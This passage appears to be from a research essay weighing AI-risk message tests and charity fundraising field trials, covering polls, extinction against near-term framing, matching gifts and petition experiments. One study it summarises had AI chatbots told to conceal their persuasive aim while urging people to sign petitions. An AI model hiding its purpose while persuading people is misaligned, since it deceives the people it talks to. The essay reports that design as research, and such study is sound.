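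Some kinds of concern may have grown. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Such a rise would be compatible with the flat results in the table, because a person who already thought AI was harmful can become much more alarmed without changing their answer to a question that offers only harm or good.

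AI did not become a leading issue in the November midterm elections. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. An AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The share of Americans naming inflation as their top issue reached a new high in early October (YouGov, *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue*, 2026). Since people can name only one top issue, growing worry about prices can keep AI low on the list even if worry about AI also grows.

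Even a clear change between spring and autumn would not have shown that the break-ins caused it, because other worries about AI were growing over the same period. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers afraid that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27%. *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) reports that concern about AI's effects on the environment also rose. Local fights over data centres and an election campaign gave people further reasons to change their minds.

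The comparison also depends on what would have happened without the news. Quinnipiac's harm figure had been rising by about a point a month until March. If that trend had continued, it would have reached 61% by late September, eight points above the actual result. That would imply that the break-ins made Americans less worried about AI, which is hard to believe. If opinion would instead have stayed at its March level, the break-ins made almost no difference. The polls cannot show which assumption is right.

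Pollsters could measure an event's effect better by interviewing the same people before and after it, or by comparing interviews from the days on either side of it, which leaves little time for slow trends to affect the results. Gallup's July poll ended on 19 July, one day before Fadilpašić's report, so it has no interviews from after the report. Researchers could also compare people who had heard about the break-ins with people who had not, but those who follow AI news probably already differed from the rest.

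There is no clear sign that public giving rose. Coefficient Giving's large commitments in August and Beckers's €50 million in September came from major donors, and Coefficient had already expected months earlier to expand its AI grants. A rise in giving by mass donors would be hard to detect. If their gifts, roughly $7 million a year, had doubled for two months after the news, the extra $1.2 million would be less than a thousandth of the money Manifund expects the field to receive in 2026. The charities record the date of every gift, and a jump in first-time donors in the week after 20 July would be better evidence than any of these polls that the news led people to give.

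## Message tests on AI risk

Polls show how people feel about AI now, but not how they would respond if campaigners talked about it differently. Some campaigners prefer to talk about extinction, since that is what they most want to prevent. Others prefer to talk about near-term harms, since more people have worried about losing a job than about humanity losing control of AI. Researchers have tested both kinds of message in survey experiments, in focus groups and at a public lecture. They mostly measured concern, support for rules and stated intentions. A few recorded petition signatures, which is the closest these studies came to measuring donations.

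### Headlines about extinction

Critics of extinction warnings argue that they distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. They were recruited through Prolific, a paid survey website, between February and June 2024. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across topics.

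The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last. Concern about present harms did not reliably fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In the last and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. The extinction headlines may also have made people see AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, but this was clear only in the first experiment.

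People thought extinction was less likely than present harms, but they rated the impact about equally if either happened. This may be another case of scope neglect, or people may give anything serious a high score and have no room left on the scale for something worse.

All these ratings measure concern, the lowest step of the ladder. The researchers also measured whether people would support and sign a petition, but the article gives no results for either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, adds that the experiments do not settle whether extinction warnings affect how institutions set agendas and spend money. That is a different question because a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between two kinds of harm that a survey respondent can worry about at the same time.

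### Articles, stories and a lecture

Longer messages might have more effect than headlines. In a study for a master's degree at Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles warned that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. One focused on the danger, another on promising work to reduce it, and the third moved from the danger to the remedies.

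The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Nine per cent of its readers put the risk at the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. The frightening and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read about the risks or discuss them.

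Johanna thinks the hopeful article did well partly because readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. But the study measured these beliefs without varying them, and it used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the articles could explain the result. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Stories about individuals may increase concern too. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. The researchers wrote pairs of short stories about AI risks, including deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One story in each pair followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Each of the 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, read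 one story. Every story raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more. Readers also found these more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference.

The most compelling story in Ward's experiment was the only invented one, about a future victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. Writers can therefore give a harm that has not happened a victim by inventing one. Such a story may not bring in money, though. Ward's experiment measured only concern, and Moche and colleagues' imagery task upset people without increasing how much they offered.

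Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, also got the highest scores with a story, this one about humans gradually losing control, but the evidence is weaker. A hundred people, 20 of them Wilson's friends and family, each read one of four short texts on catastrophic AI risk. Afterwards 79% said the text had made them more concerned and 81% more supportive of regulation. There was no control group, and people who have just read a warning may say out of politeness that it affected them. The differences between the texts could also easily be due to chance.

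*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard lecture in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about the book's argument. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and the researchers matched before-and-after responses from 89 of them.

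The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more.

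| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

The top row is less encouraging for campaigners than it looks. Most of the public are newcomers, but newcomers who choose to spend an evening at a lecture on human extinction are unusual. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Kestin and Soares were studying their own event, and they had no comparison group. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because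 they were unconvinced, the averages overstate the talk's effect. The survey did not ask about donations, although a lecture by the head of a charity was a natural place to measure them.

### Ranking extinction against other harms

Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 messages in October 2025, three on each of six themes. The 1,063 American participants each completed 15 rounds, choosing the most and least compelling of four random messages in each round. Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

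This method is good at ordering messages, because participants cannot call every message compelling. They saw each message about 3,500 times in total, so luck is unlikely to explain the order. But some message has to come last even if all 18 are persuasive, and without a control group the test cannot show whether any changed minds. Each theme's score is also based on only three messages. One message about a chatbot therapist was so unpopular that it lowered the score of the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about average.

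The researchers wanted to know which messages would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. The closest their test came to measuring action was asking people what they intended to do, and people may not know what would move them. In a study of chatbots, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), some strategies got more people to sign a petition without significantly changing their opinions.

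The organisers also favoured near-term framing. They came from Seismic, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, and they present the test as confirming a case they had already made from psychology and polling. They kept the messages similar in length, but supporters of extinction framing might have written better messages about extinction.

Their own focus groups weaken the case for leading with jobs. Participants cared a great deal about work but rarely connected their own risk of losing it with politics, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) similarly found that pessimism about AI's effect on jobs was widespread among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but that AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue.

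Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a larger trial with 3,467 British adults. It randomly assigned them different texts about AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post by a technology founder, gives the results as an index. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

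An index like this ranks the messages but does not show how much any of them achieved. Suppose that 100 stands for the gain from the best message and 0 for no gain over a control group. Scores of 100 for environmental harm and 14 for extinction could then mean that reading about environmental harm raised willingness to act from 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale, while reading about extinction raised it to 3.14. They could also mean increases to only 3.1 and 3.014, in which case the choice of message would hardly matter. The post does not define zero or report how uncertain the scores are, so the gap between 58 and 38 may not be real.

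The index also does not measure concern. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that Social Change Lab found the greatest concern about AI in warfare, and infers that warfare is the harm most likely to provoke a protest movement. But people were most willing to act on environmental harm. They may fear autonomous weapons more but think they can do more about a data centre.

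According to the post, over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing a petition is closer to real political action than what Trippenbach and colleagues measured. But the post's single overall figure does not show whether signing differed by message, for example between people who read about the environment and people who read about extinction. Without the rate in a control group, it also does not show how many people would have signed anyway.

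Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund planned eight conditions. If the trial kept all eight, each group had about 430 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of eight percentage points in signing rates. An increase from 25% to 29% would be valuable to a campaign, but the trial would probably miss it. The proposal lists the risk that messages that work in a controlled setting will fail in real campaigns.

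### Why extinction ranks low

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of extinction messages to people's avoidance of death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the lack of any personal reference point. They acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence from AI messages. The other studies allow at least a rough check of these explanations.

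The argument about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own mortality defend themselves by clinging to their existing views and dismissing the message. If this were the main obstacle, frightening messages should have little effect or backfire. Yet Johanna's frightening article raised perceived risk and support for a pause more than the gentler ones did. Johanna measured reactions right after people read the articles, so they could still have dismissed the message later.

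The theory also doesn't easily explain some cases that Trippenbach and colleagues count as successes. The chatbot suicides that set off a surge of internet searches are stories about death, and so is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with influencing public opinion. They answer that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered bombed cities. But this is an argument about personal reference, and it implies that people will face a message about mass death if they can relate to it.

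Poor intuition about growth cannot explain on its own why messages about jobs ranked above messages about extinction. People may well find predictions of very fast AI progress unrealistic because they underestimate repeated doubling. Most find it hard to imagine that something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. But mass unemployment through AI also depends on fast progress, and messages about jobs ranked first.

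Making a risk personal has better support. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives under different policies, with 1,007 people on science funding and 894 on satellite security. Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's account did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations respectively, which is small to moderate. Since this worked for satellite security, it would probably work for AI takeover too. But in the 63-country climate study, the exercise that made the danger feel closer increased belief in climate change without getting people to plant more trees.

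A simpler explanation is that many people find extinction implausible. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated it less likely than present harms, and Johanna's readers found the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one. If so, real events might persuade people more than careful wording. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups, in July and August 2026, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they react to each part of a message.

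In the July round, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Engagious reports that this had a sizable persuasive effect and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering. Most had not heard of the break-in, which may help explain why national polls moved so little after the news.

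The comparison is informal, and the summary gives no scores or group sizes. Engagious also made other changes to the script, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber. Still, the result is more consistent with people doubting the danger than with them finding it unbearable to think about, because the August script was at least as alarming as the July one and people took it more seriously.

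### Large numbers or the right policies

Supporters of near-term framing make a political argument as well as a psychological one. When voters care little about an issue, lobbyists and officials have more influence over it, and AI companies can afford many lobbyists. To counter them, campaigners need many people and have to start with what those people already care about. The forum post contrasts PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania, which got over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

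The contrast exaggerates the effect of framing. It takes a minute to sign a petition and much of a day to attend a protest. People who live near a proposed data centre may also face higher bills, and they are asking local officials for one decision. Economic theory predicts that people contribute more when their contribution makes a visible difference. Each signature does so in a small town, while one more marcher has no visible effect on the risk of extinction. People might join a local campaign because they can win it, however the organisers frame it.

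Supporters of extinction framing can reply that attracting many people helps little if those people demand policies that don't address the main danger. Age limits for chatbots would protect children but do nothing to prevent humans losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that campaigns about present harms could get no further than such measures, or could provoke a backlash in which people dismiss AI risk as a moral panic. People who join a campaign to protect jobs might also oppose a pause in AI development if it threatened to cause a recession.

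Johanna's study is the best experimental evidence for this side, because articles about catastrophe raised support for both a federal regulator and a pause. Hoes and Gilardi add that extinction headlines do not reliably reduce concern about present harms, so the framing may have little downside. Extinction warnings also seem to work with some politicians. According to the forum post, ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, persuaded over a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. But a campaigner can spend an hour answering a politician's questions, while most members of the public will only see a headline or an advert.

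Supporters of near-term framing can answer that the public already backs most of the policies. In the first Engagious round, people supported six measures, including government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Conservatives liked specific measures more than the general idea of regulation. *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 84% wanted Congress to ensure that the risk of losing control is addressed. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, but these figures resemble those from independent pollsters.

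Wording still affects support. The institute found that support for AI oversight ranged from 78% down to 59% depending on how it described the idea, with national-security tests of the most capable models getting the least. Extinction messages also have more room to raise support for drastic measures, since only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to halt the development of powerful systems. Mentioning extinction is therefore probably necessary in a campaign to halt development, though hardly needed in one for an off switch.

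Neither side has shown that its messages make AI a higher priority. Trippenbach and colleagues' argument depends on salience, but their test measured which messages people found compelling. Someone may find a message about jobs very compelling and still vote based on food prices.

Engagious recommends a compromise that starts with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covers the Hugging Face break-in, then catastrophe, and ends with specific laws. This worked with men and women of both ideologies, but Engagious reports no comparison with a script that starts with catastrophe. The story of a real attack may explain most of the effect, in which case the order would matter little.

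### From data centres to loss of control

Near-term campaigns reduce long-term risk only if the support they win carries over to work on that risk. The closest experiment tested messages about AI's electricity use. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), some of 2,142 Americans read a short text saying that AI uses as much energy as whole countries, others read that AI can save energy, and a control group read neither text. The table shows how much each text changed the average answer compared with the control group, on scales from −100 to 100.

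| Question | Negative text | Positive text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| AI's effect on humanity | −10.5 | +1.8 |
| AI's effect on the person's own life | −5.7 | +3.3 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | +5.4 | −4.2 |

The negative text made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, but this change was only about a third as large as the change in their view of AI's effect on the environment. The positive text had no reliable effect on views about humanity. Bad news about one kind of harm can therefore worsen people's general view of AI. But the question about humanity did not mention extinction or loss of control, so people may simply have liked AI less. The increase in support for regulation was small, and it was statistically significant only because the researchers had predicted its direction and used a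 one-sided test. It also concerned environmental rules, which would not prevent an AI takeover.

The first Engagious round suggests that concern about AI's present harms does not carry over to catastrophic risk without help. The script began with present harms, in line with near-term framing, and conservatives agreed that AI harms people now. But they remained unconvinced about catastrophe until Engagious added a real incident.

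Public support for action on present harms could also lead to laws that reduce long-term risk, even if voters never think about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a scandal over chatbot suicides could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protection, which would also help control more dangerous systems. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy combined into a lasting environmental movement. The forum post gives a British example. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, a coroner found that harmful online content had contributed to her death, and the campaign that followed helped produce the Online Safety Act. Ministers have since added new offences to the Act without starting again, and in 2026 extended it to chatbots.

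The Act, however, deals with online content, which is far from the control of advanced AI. In the same 2025 session, California passed a law on companion chatbots and SB 53, which requires leading AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Concern about narrow harms may have carried over to SB 53, or legislators may be willing to act on catastrophic risk directly, even when hardly any voters rank AI as a priority. The post describes the step from narrow harms to rules for the most advanced AI as unproven and "the claim most worth testing".

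Donations are even less likely to carry over. The post counts more than 800 American community groups that oppose data centres. If each had 1,800 supporters, as many as signed the Pennsylvania petition, they would have about 1.4 million in total. If one in a hundred of those supporters gave $50 to AI safety, they would raise $720,000, about a tenth of what the public gives now and less than 0.05% of what Manifund expects the field to receive in 2026. Most of them have no particular reason to give, since they get what they want once the data centre near them is stopped.

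## Field trials with real appeals, petitions and money

Tests of AI risk messages have measured opinions, intentions and a few petition signatures. No published randomised trial appears to have measured donations to AI safety. *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025), the funding proposal for Social Change Lab's trial, reported "virtually no empirical research" on mobilising people around AI governance. The trial later counted signatures but not donations. Common Signals, a proposed research group, writes that AI safety has "almost no public-facing research". Both were asking for money to do such research, but the absence of published trials supports their claims.

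Most evidence about real money therefore comes from other causes, whose charities have let economists randomise their letters and adverts.

### What AI campaigns have counted

ControlAI reports helping citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. PauseAI UK lists a London conference among its results and says that PauseAI's German branch then organised a petition that 150 professors signed. Without comparison groups, these figures don't show which message worked or how many people would have acted anyway.

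The most closely studied case is ControlAI's work with British politicians. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed the group's statement on superintelligence by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who had not supported the cause before their meeting, about 48.5% signed. The paper also compares ControlAI's outreach with eight other British campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote, and judges it to be among the most cost-effective options for people who take extinction risk seriously. But politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who refuse. ControlAI could measure its effect better by inviting a random half of a list of MPs first, then comparing signatures in the two halves before approaching the rest.

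Adverts make comparison easier because a campaign can run several at once. Mikhail Samin, whose nonprofit tests messages about extinction, reported in Manifund's *Testing and spreading messages to reduce AI x-risk* that getting the public to open a technical explanation could cost as little as $0.10 a click. He also acknowledged that social media companies do not show adverts to random samples of people. If older users like one advert and the companies' software shows it mostly to them, that advert can outperform the others because of its audience rather than its wording. *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org* describes survey tests of billboards and a trial radio advert by an earlier campaign that had $2,073.24 in its account.

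The closest thing to a proper field trial on AI used politicians as subjects and did not ask for money. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information, and a control group received only information about the think tank. The researchers counted link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance.

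*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that emails containing stories raised legislators' engagement by 34% compared with the control email, and emails containing expert information raised it by 28%. The difference is too small to show which worked better. Emails about ethical harms did as well as emails about competition and the economy. Legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to respond, much as newcomers to the subject changed their minds most in the Harvard lecture. But none of the emails tested an extinction framing, and they went out a year before ChatGPT was released.

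### Naming a victim in a real letter

Lesner and Rasmussen (2014), in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, sent 25,797 past donors of a charity letters that focused on either one identifiable victim or a statistical victim. The letters about an identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger donations. This agrees with the large online studies, but it is more relevant to fundraisers because the donors were spending their own money and did not know they were being studied.

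Lesner and Rasmussen also tracked what the same donors gave to the charity's other campaigns, and found some evidence that receiving a letter reduced those gifts. Some of the money a letter brings in may therefore be money the donor would have given later. This effect did not differ between the two kinds of letter.

Other researchers' field results are similar. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that the identifiable victim effect did not hold up in field experiments, but unit asking, in which donors first consider helping one person, did. People also gave more when their gift was more likely to push a campaign over its target. However, in the appeal that Small and Loewenstein tested, Habitat for Humanity raised more when it had already selected the family, so very mild identification may still help in some settings.

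### Matching gifts

For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Karlan and List wrote to 50,083 past donors of a liberal American civil liberties nonprofit in August 2005. A third received the ordinary letter. The rest were also told that another member would match their gift, at a rate of one, two or three dollars per dollar given.

| Offer | Letters | People who gave | Raised per letter, without the match |
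|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 16,687 | 1.8% | $0.81 |
| $1 for each $1 | 11,133 | 2.1% | $0.94 |
| $2 for each $1 | 11,134 | 2.3% | $1.03 |
| $3 for each $1 | 11,129 | 2.3% | $0.94 |

Taken together, the matching offers increased the number of donors by 22% and the money raised by 19%. The increase in donors is unlikely to be due to chance, but the increase in money, about 15 cents a letter, is only borderline statistically significant.

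The size of the match made no clear difference to how much people gave, although a $45 gift brought the charity $90 at the lowest rate and $180 at the highest. Karlan and List suggest that their data can test for scope neglect with real money, which the bird survey did not use. The test is not very precise, since the highest rate could have raised gifts by as much as 23 cents a letter compared with the lowest without the trial detecting it. Still, if donors cared mainly about results, it is odd that doubling the result of each dollar had no visible effect.

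If the size of a match does not matter, matching may work because donors take it as a sign that someone who knows the charity trusts it, or because it gives them a reason to donate now. Either effect would help AI safety groups, whose work is hard for newcomers to judge.

The matching donor got a small return in the one-for-one group, where $10,431 of matching money brought in only about $1,400 in extra gifts, or 13 cents per matching dollar, because most of the people who gave would have given anyway. Caviola and Greene got about $2.60 per matching dollar, but they were rewarding people for moving money to a more effective charity, which seems to be easier than getting people to give more.

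AI safety groups already use donation matching. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* explains that groups applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund can take part of a grant as matching pledges, and AI Safety Camp, which trains newcomers, has run a donation drive with such a match. Any such group could find out how much the offer of a match increases giving by matching every gift but mentioning the match to only a random half of its mailing list.

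Karlan and List also found that the match raised 55% more money in states that George W. Bush had won in 2004 and almost no extra money in the others. They think a donor's political surroundings matter. A gap between subgroups can easily be luck, but this one is still a reason not to assume that a result from one group of donors will hold for another.

### Scientific evidence in the envelope

Donors commonly say they want to give to effective charities. Karlan and Wood (2014) tested whether they do in *The Effect of Effectiveness*. Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that supports small lenders in poor countries, sent 34,673 letters to past donors in two rounds, in June 2007 and October 2008. The letters told the story of a poor woman, and in some of them a paragraph about research replaced a warmer one. The 2008 version reported that women in the charity's programme in Peru had 16%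 higher business profits than women who were not offered it, and 27% higher profits in bad months.

On average, the evidence changed neither the number of donors nor the amount they gave. Karlan and Wood then looked separately at recent donors, because they were more likely to open the envelope, and split them by the size of their past gifts.

| Recent donors | Average share who gave | Effect of the evidence | Average gift per letter | Effect of the evidence |
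|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had given $100 or more | 32.8% | +2.2 points | $92.17 | +$12.98 |
| Had given less than $100 | 27.5% | −1.4 points | $9.17 | −$0.81 |

Karlan and Wood argue that larger donors are more often altruists, who want results, while smaller donors more often give for the warm glow, which a paragraph of statistics can spoil. Warm glow was also almost the only thing that determined the size of a small gift in the earlier example of the person with $50,000.

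I would not rely much on the split, because only the $12.98 difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold, and none of the differences is significant when the analysis includes donors who had not given recently.

The statistics also replaced a warmer paragraph, so small donors who gave less may have disliked the statistics or missed the paragraph. Someone who gives a charity $100 is still a mass donor, so the trial cannot show how very large donors such as Moskovitz or Tallinn would react to this kind of letter. Few AI safety groups could send such a letter, because most have no trial like the one in Peru to report.

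### Appeals to the donor's own satisfaction

*Do Appeals to Donor Benefits Raise More Money* reports a much larger trial that directly tested warm glow, the good feeling of giving, among 540,000 people in Alaska. It was run with the state's charitable giving programme. People who received a message about that feeling were 4.5% more likely to give than the control group, and they gave 20% more. A message about the benefit to recipients had no effect on average donations. The warm-glow message still had an effect the following year.

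An AI safety charity could copy this approach, since it can tell donors they will feel proud of giving without having to prove its results. But the Alaskans were choosing among charities in an established programme. The message may have made people more willing to give in general, which would not help a cause few of them would think of.

Donations may depend heavily on which needs an appeal brings to mind. In *Giving from Cues*, Henkel, Oslislo and Schwerter (2026) ran a field experiment with 105,000 donors in which one appeal referred to the donor's fellow donors. This cut donations by 33%, although the charity had expected it to increase them. Henkel and colleagues think the reference made people think of needs close to home, which weakened an appeal for needs elsewhere. Their online experiments support this explanation: cues about global needs raised gifts to an international cause, and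 cues about local needs lowered them.

If they are right, near-term framing carries a risk that surveys would not reveal. An appeal that opens with the local data centre might remind readers of other local causes, such as the food bank. Nobody has tested this for AI, but a loss of a third is larger than the average gain from Karlan and List's matching offers (19%) or from the warm-glow message in Alaska (20%). A charity that changes its appeal without testing it could therefore lose money.

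### Urgent adverts and polite ones

Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, is a useful comparison for AI campaigners for its name alone. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with its British branch on Facebook adverts for local talks. The adverts reached more than 350,000 users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Half of the designs told people to act, with wording like "don't stand by idly", and the others invited them politely. Each version came with a picture of a protest, flooding or a diverse group of people.

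The urgent wording beat the polite wording and did best alongside the flood pictures. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that people in earlier focus groups had said they preferred the polite request. Their preference may have been sincere, since someone can find one message more pleasant and still be more likely to click on another.

*Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) explains the result by arguing that a polite invitation to act on an emergency makes the emergency less believable, because the tone does not fit the situation. If so, urgent wording should work for AI only among people who already accept that there is an emergency, and polls suggest that most people do not expect an AI catastrophe. The winning advert's flood pictures also showed a harm that British people know from the news, so the advert combined the urgency favoured by supporters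 of extinction framing with the visible harm favoured by supporters of near-term framing.

Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026)*, reports that even the winning advert had a click rate of only about 2% in the most responsive city and 1.5% in the other two. The trial could not measure how many of the people who clicked came to a talk, and some may have clicked out of curiosity or hostility. Samin's warning about audiences may also apply, because users over 45 were more likely to click. If Facebook showed some adverts to more of them, part of the difference between adverts would come from age.

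### Students with ten dollars

Two studies on recruited participants measured real outcomes. In the smaller one, *Climate Donations Inspired by Evidence-Based Fundraising* (Ryba, Dry and Connell, 2022), Australian students received $10 each and saw one of three appeals for a rainforest charity. The strongest appeal used features that earlier studies had recommended. It gave the emissions avoided per dollar, quoted a university researcher and described consequences in Australia that year. The weakest promised a feeling of satisfaction and described consequences on another continent in a future century.

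Students gave an average of $6.83 after the strongest appeal, $5.83 after the middle one and $5.59 after the weakest. Only 70 students gave complete answers, and 15 of them were giving imaginary money because the pandemic had closed the campus. A gap of $1.24 between groups of 24 and 22 students could easily be due to chance, and reliably detecting a difference that size would take about 135 students per appeal. Ryba and colleagues found a significant effect with their model, but it was no longer significant when they dropped some of the model's terms.

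The strongest and weakest appeals also differed in eight ways, so the result cannot show whether nearness, evidence or something else helped. Its finding on warm glow points in the opposite direction to that of the Alaskan trial, which was several thousand times larger and deserves more weight.

### Signing after a talk with a chatbot

The larger study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, included 8,000 British adults in September 2025 and 9,950 responses in March 2026. Participants talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. The model tried to persuade most of them to sign a real petition, and it discussed a neutral subject such as recycling with a control group. Everyone could then sign the petition on a separate website with their name and email address.

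The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first round and by 19.7 points in the second, which used new strategies. In the first round, people also gave the organisation behind the petition £0.08 more, or about 5% of their bonus, which ranged from £0.50 to £4. They worked slightly harder at a clicking task that earned the organisation money, but this effect was no longer significant when the analysis excluded the petition on child poverty.

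None of the ten petitions concerned AI safety, but Liberty's opposed facial recognition, a present use of AI, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's aimed to prevent a catastrophe. The others covered subjects such as voting reform, pigs, trees and asylum seekers. The effects in the first round were fairly consistent across the petitions, including the one on nuclear war, so a cause that aims to prevent a disaster is not obviously harder to promote in this way.

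The study is most useful for comparing opinions with behaviour. In the first round, fact-heavy conversations raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for other conversations, but the two kinds raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points respectively). In the second round, the factual strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of eight at getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points. Across the versions of the conversation, the effect on opinion had almost no relation to the effect on signing (r = 0.05 and r = 0.18).

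Those correlations rest on only 15 and 8 versions, too few to rule out a moderate link. All eight strategies in the second round raised signing by similar amounts, so there was little variation for opinions to predict. Even so, the message that changed the most minds gained the fewest signatures.

A further analysis suggests this is because opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. If the same is true of AI, the 73% of Americans who are concerned may need less argument about the danger and more of a push to act. Simply asking them may not be enough, though, because the control group also had the chance to sign.

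Charities would struggle to copy the method. The researchers paid people to have the conversation and told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade them. An AI safety charity in particular could hardly hide that from its supporters. Participants also gave the extra £0.08 out of a bonus, not their wages.

Oxley and Searing (2025), in *Emotions vs Efficiency in Fundraising Appeals*, have registered a study that tests emotional appeals against appeals about efficiency, both in a laboratory and in real fundraising. Comparing the two settings would show how well laboratory results predict results in real fundraising.

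### What a decisive trial needs

Suppose that 2% of people give after an ordinary AI safety appeal, and a better one would raise this to 2.5%. The number of people who must receive each appeal is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

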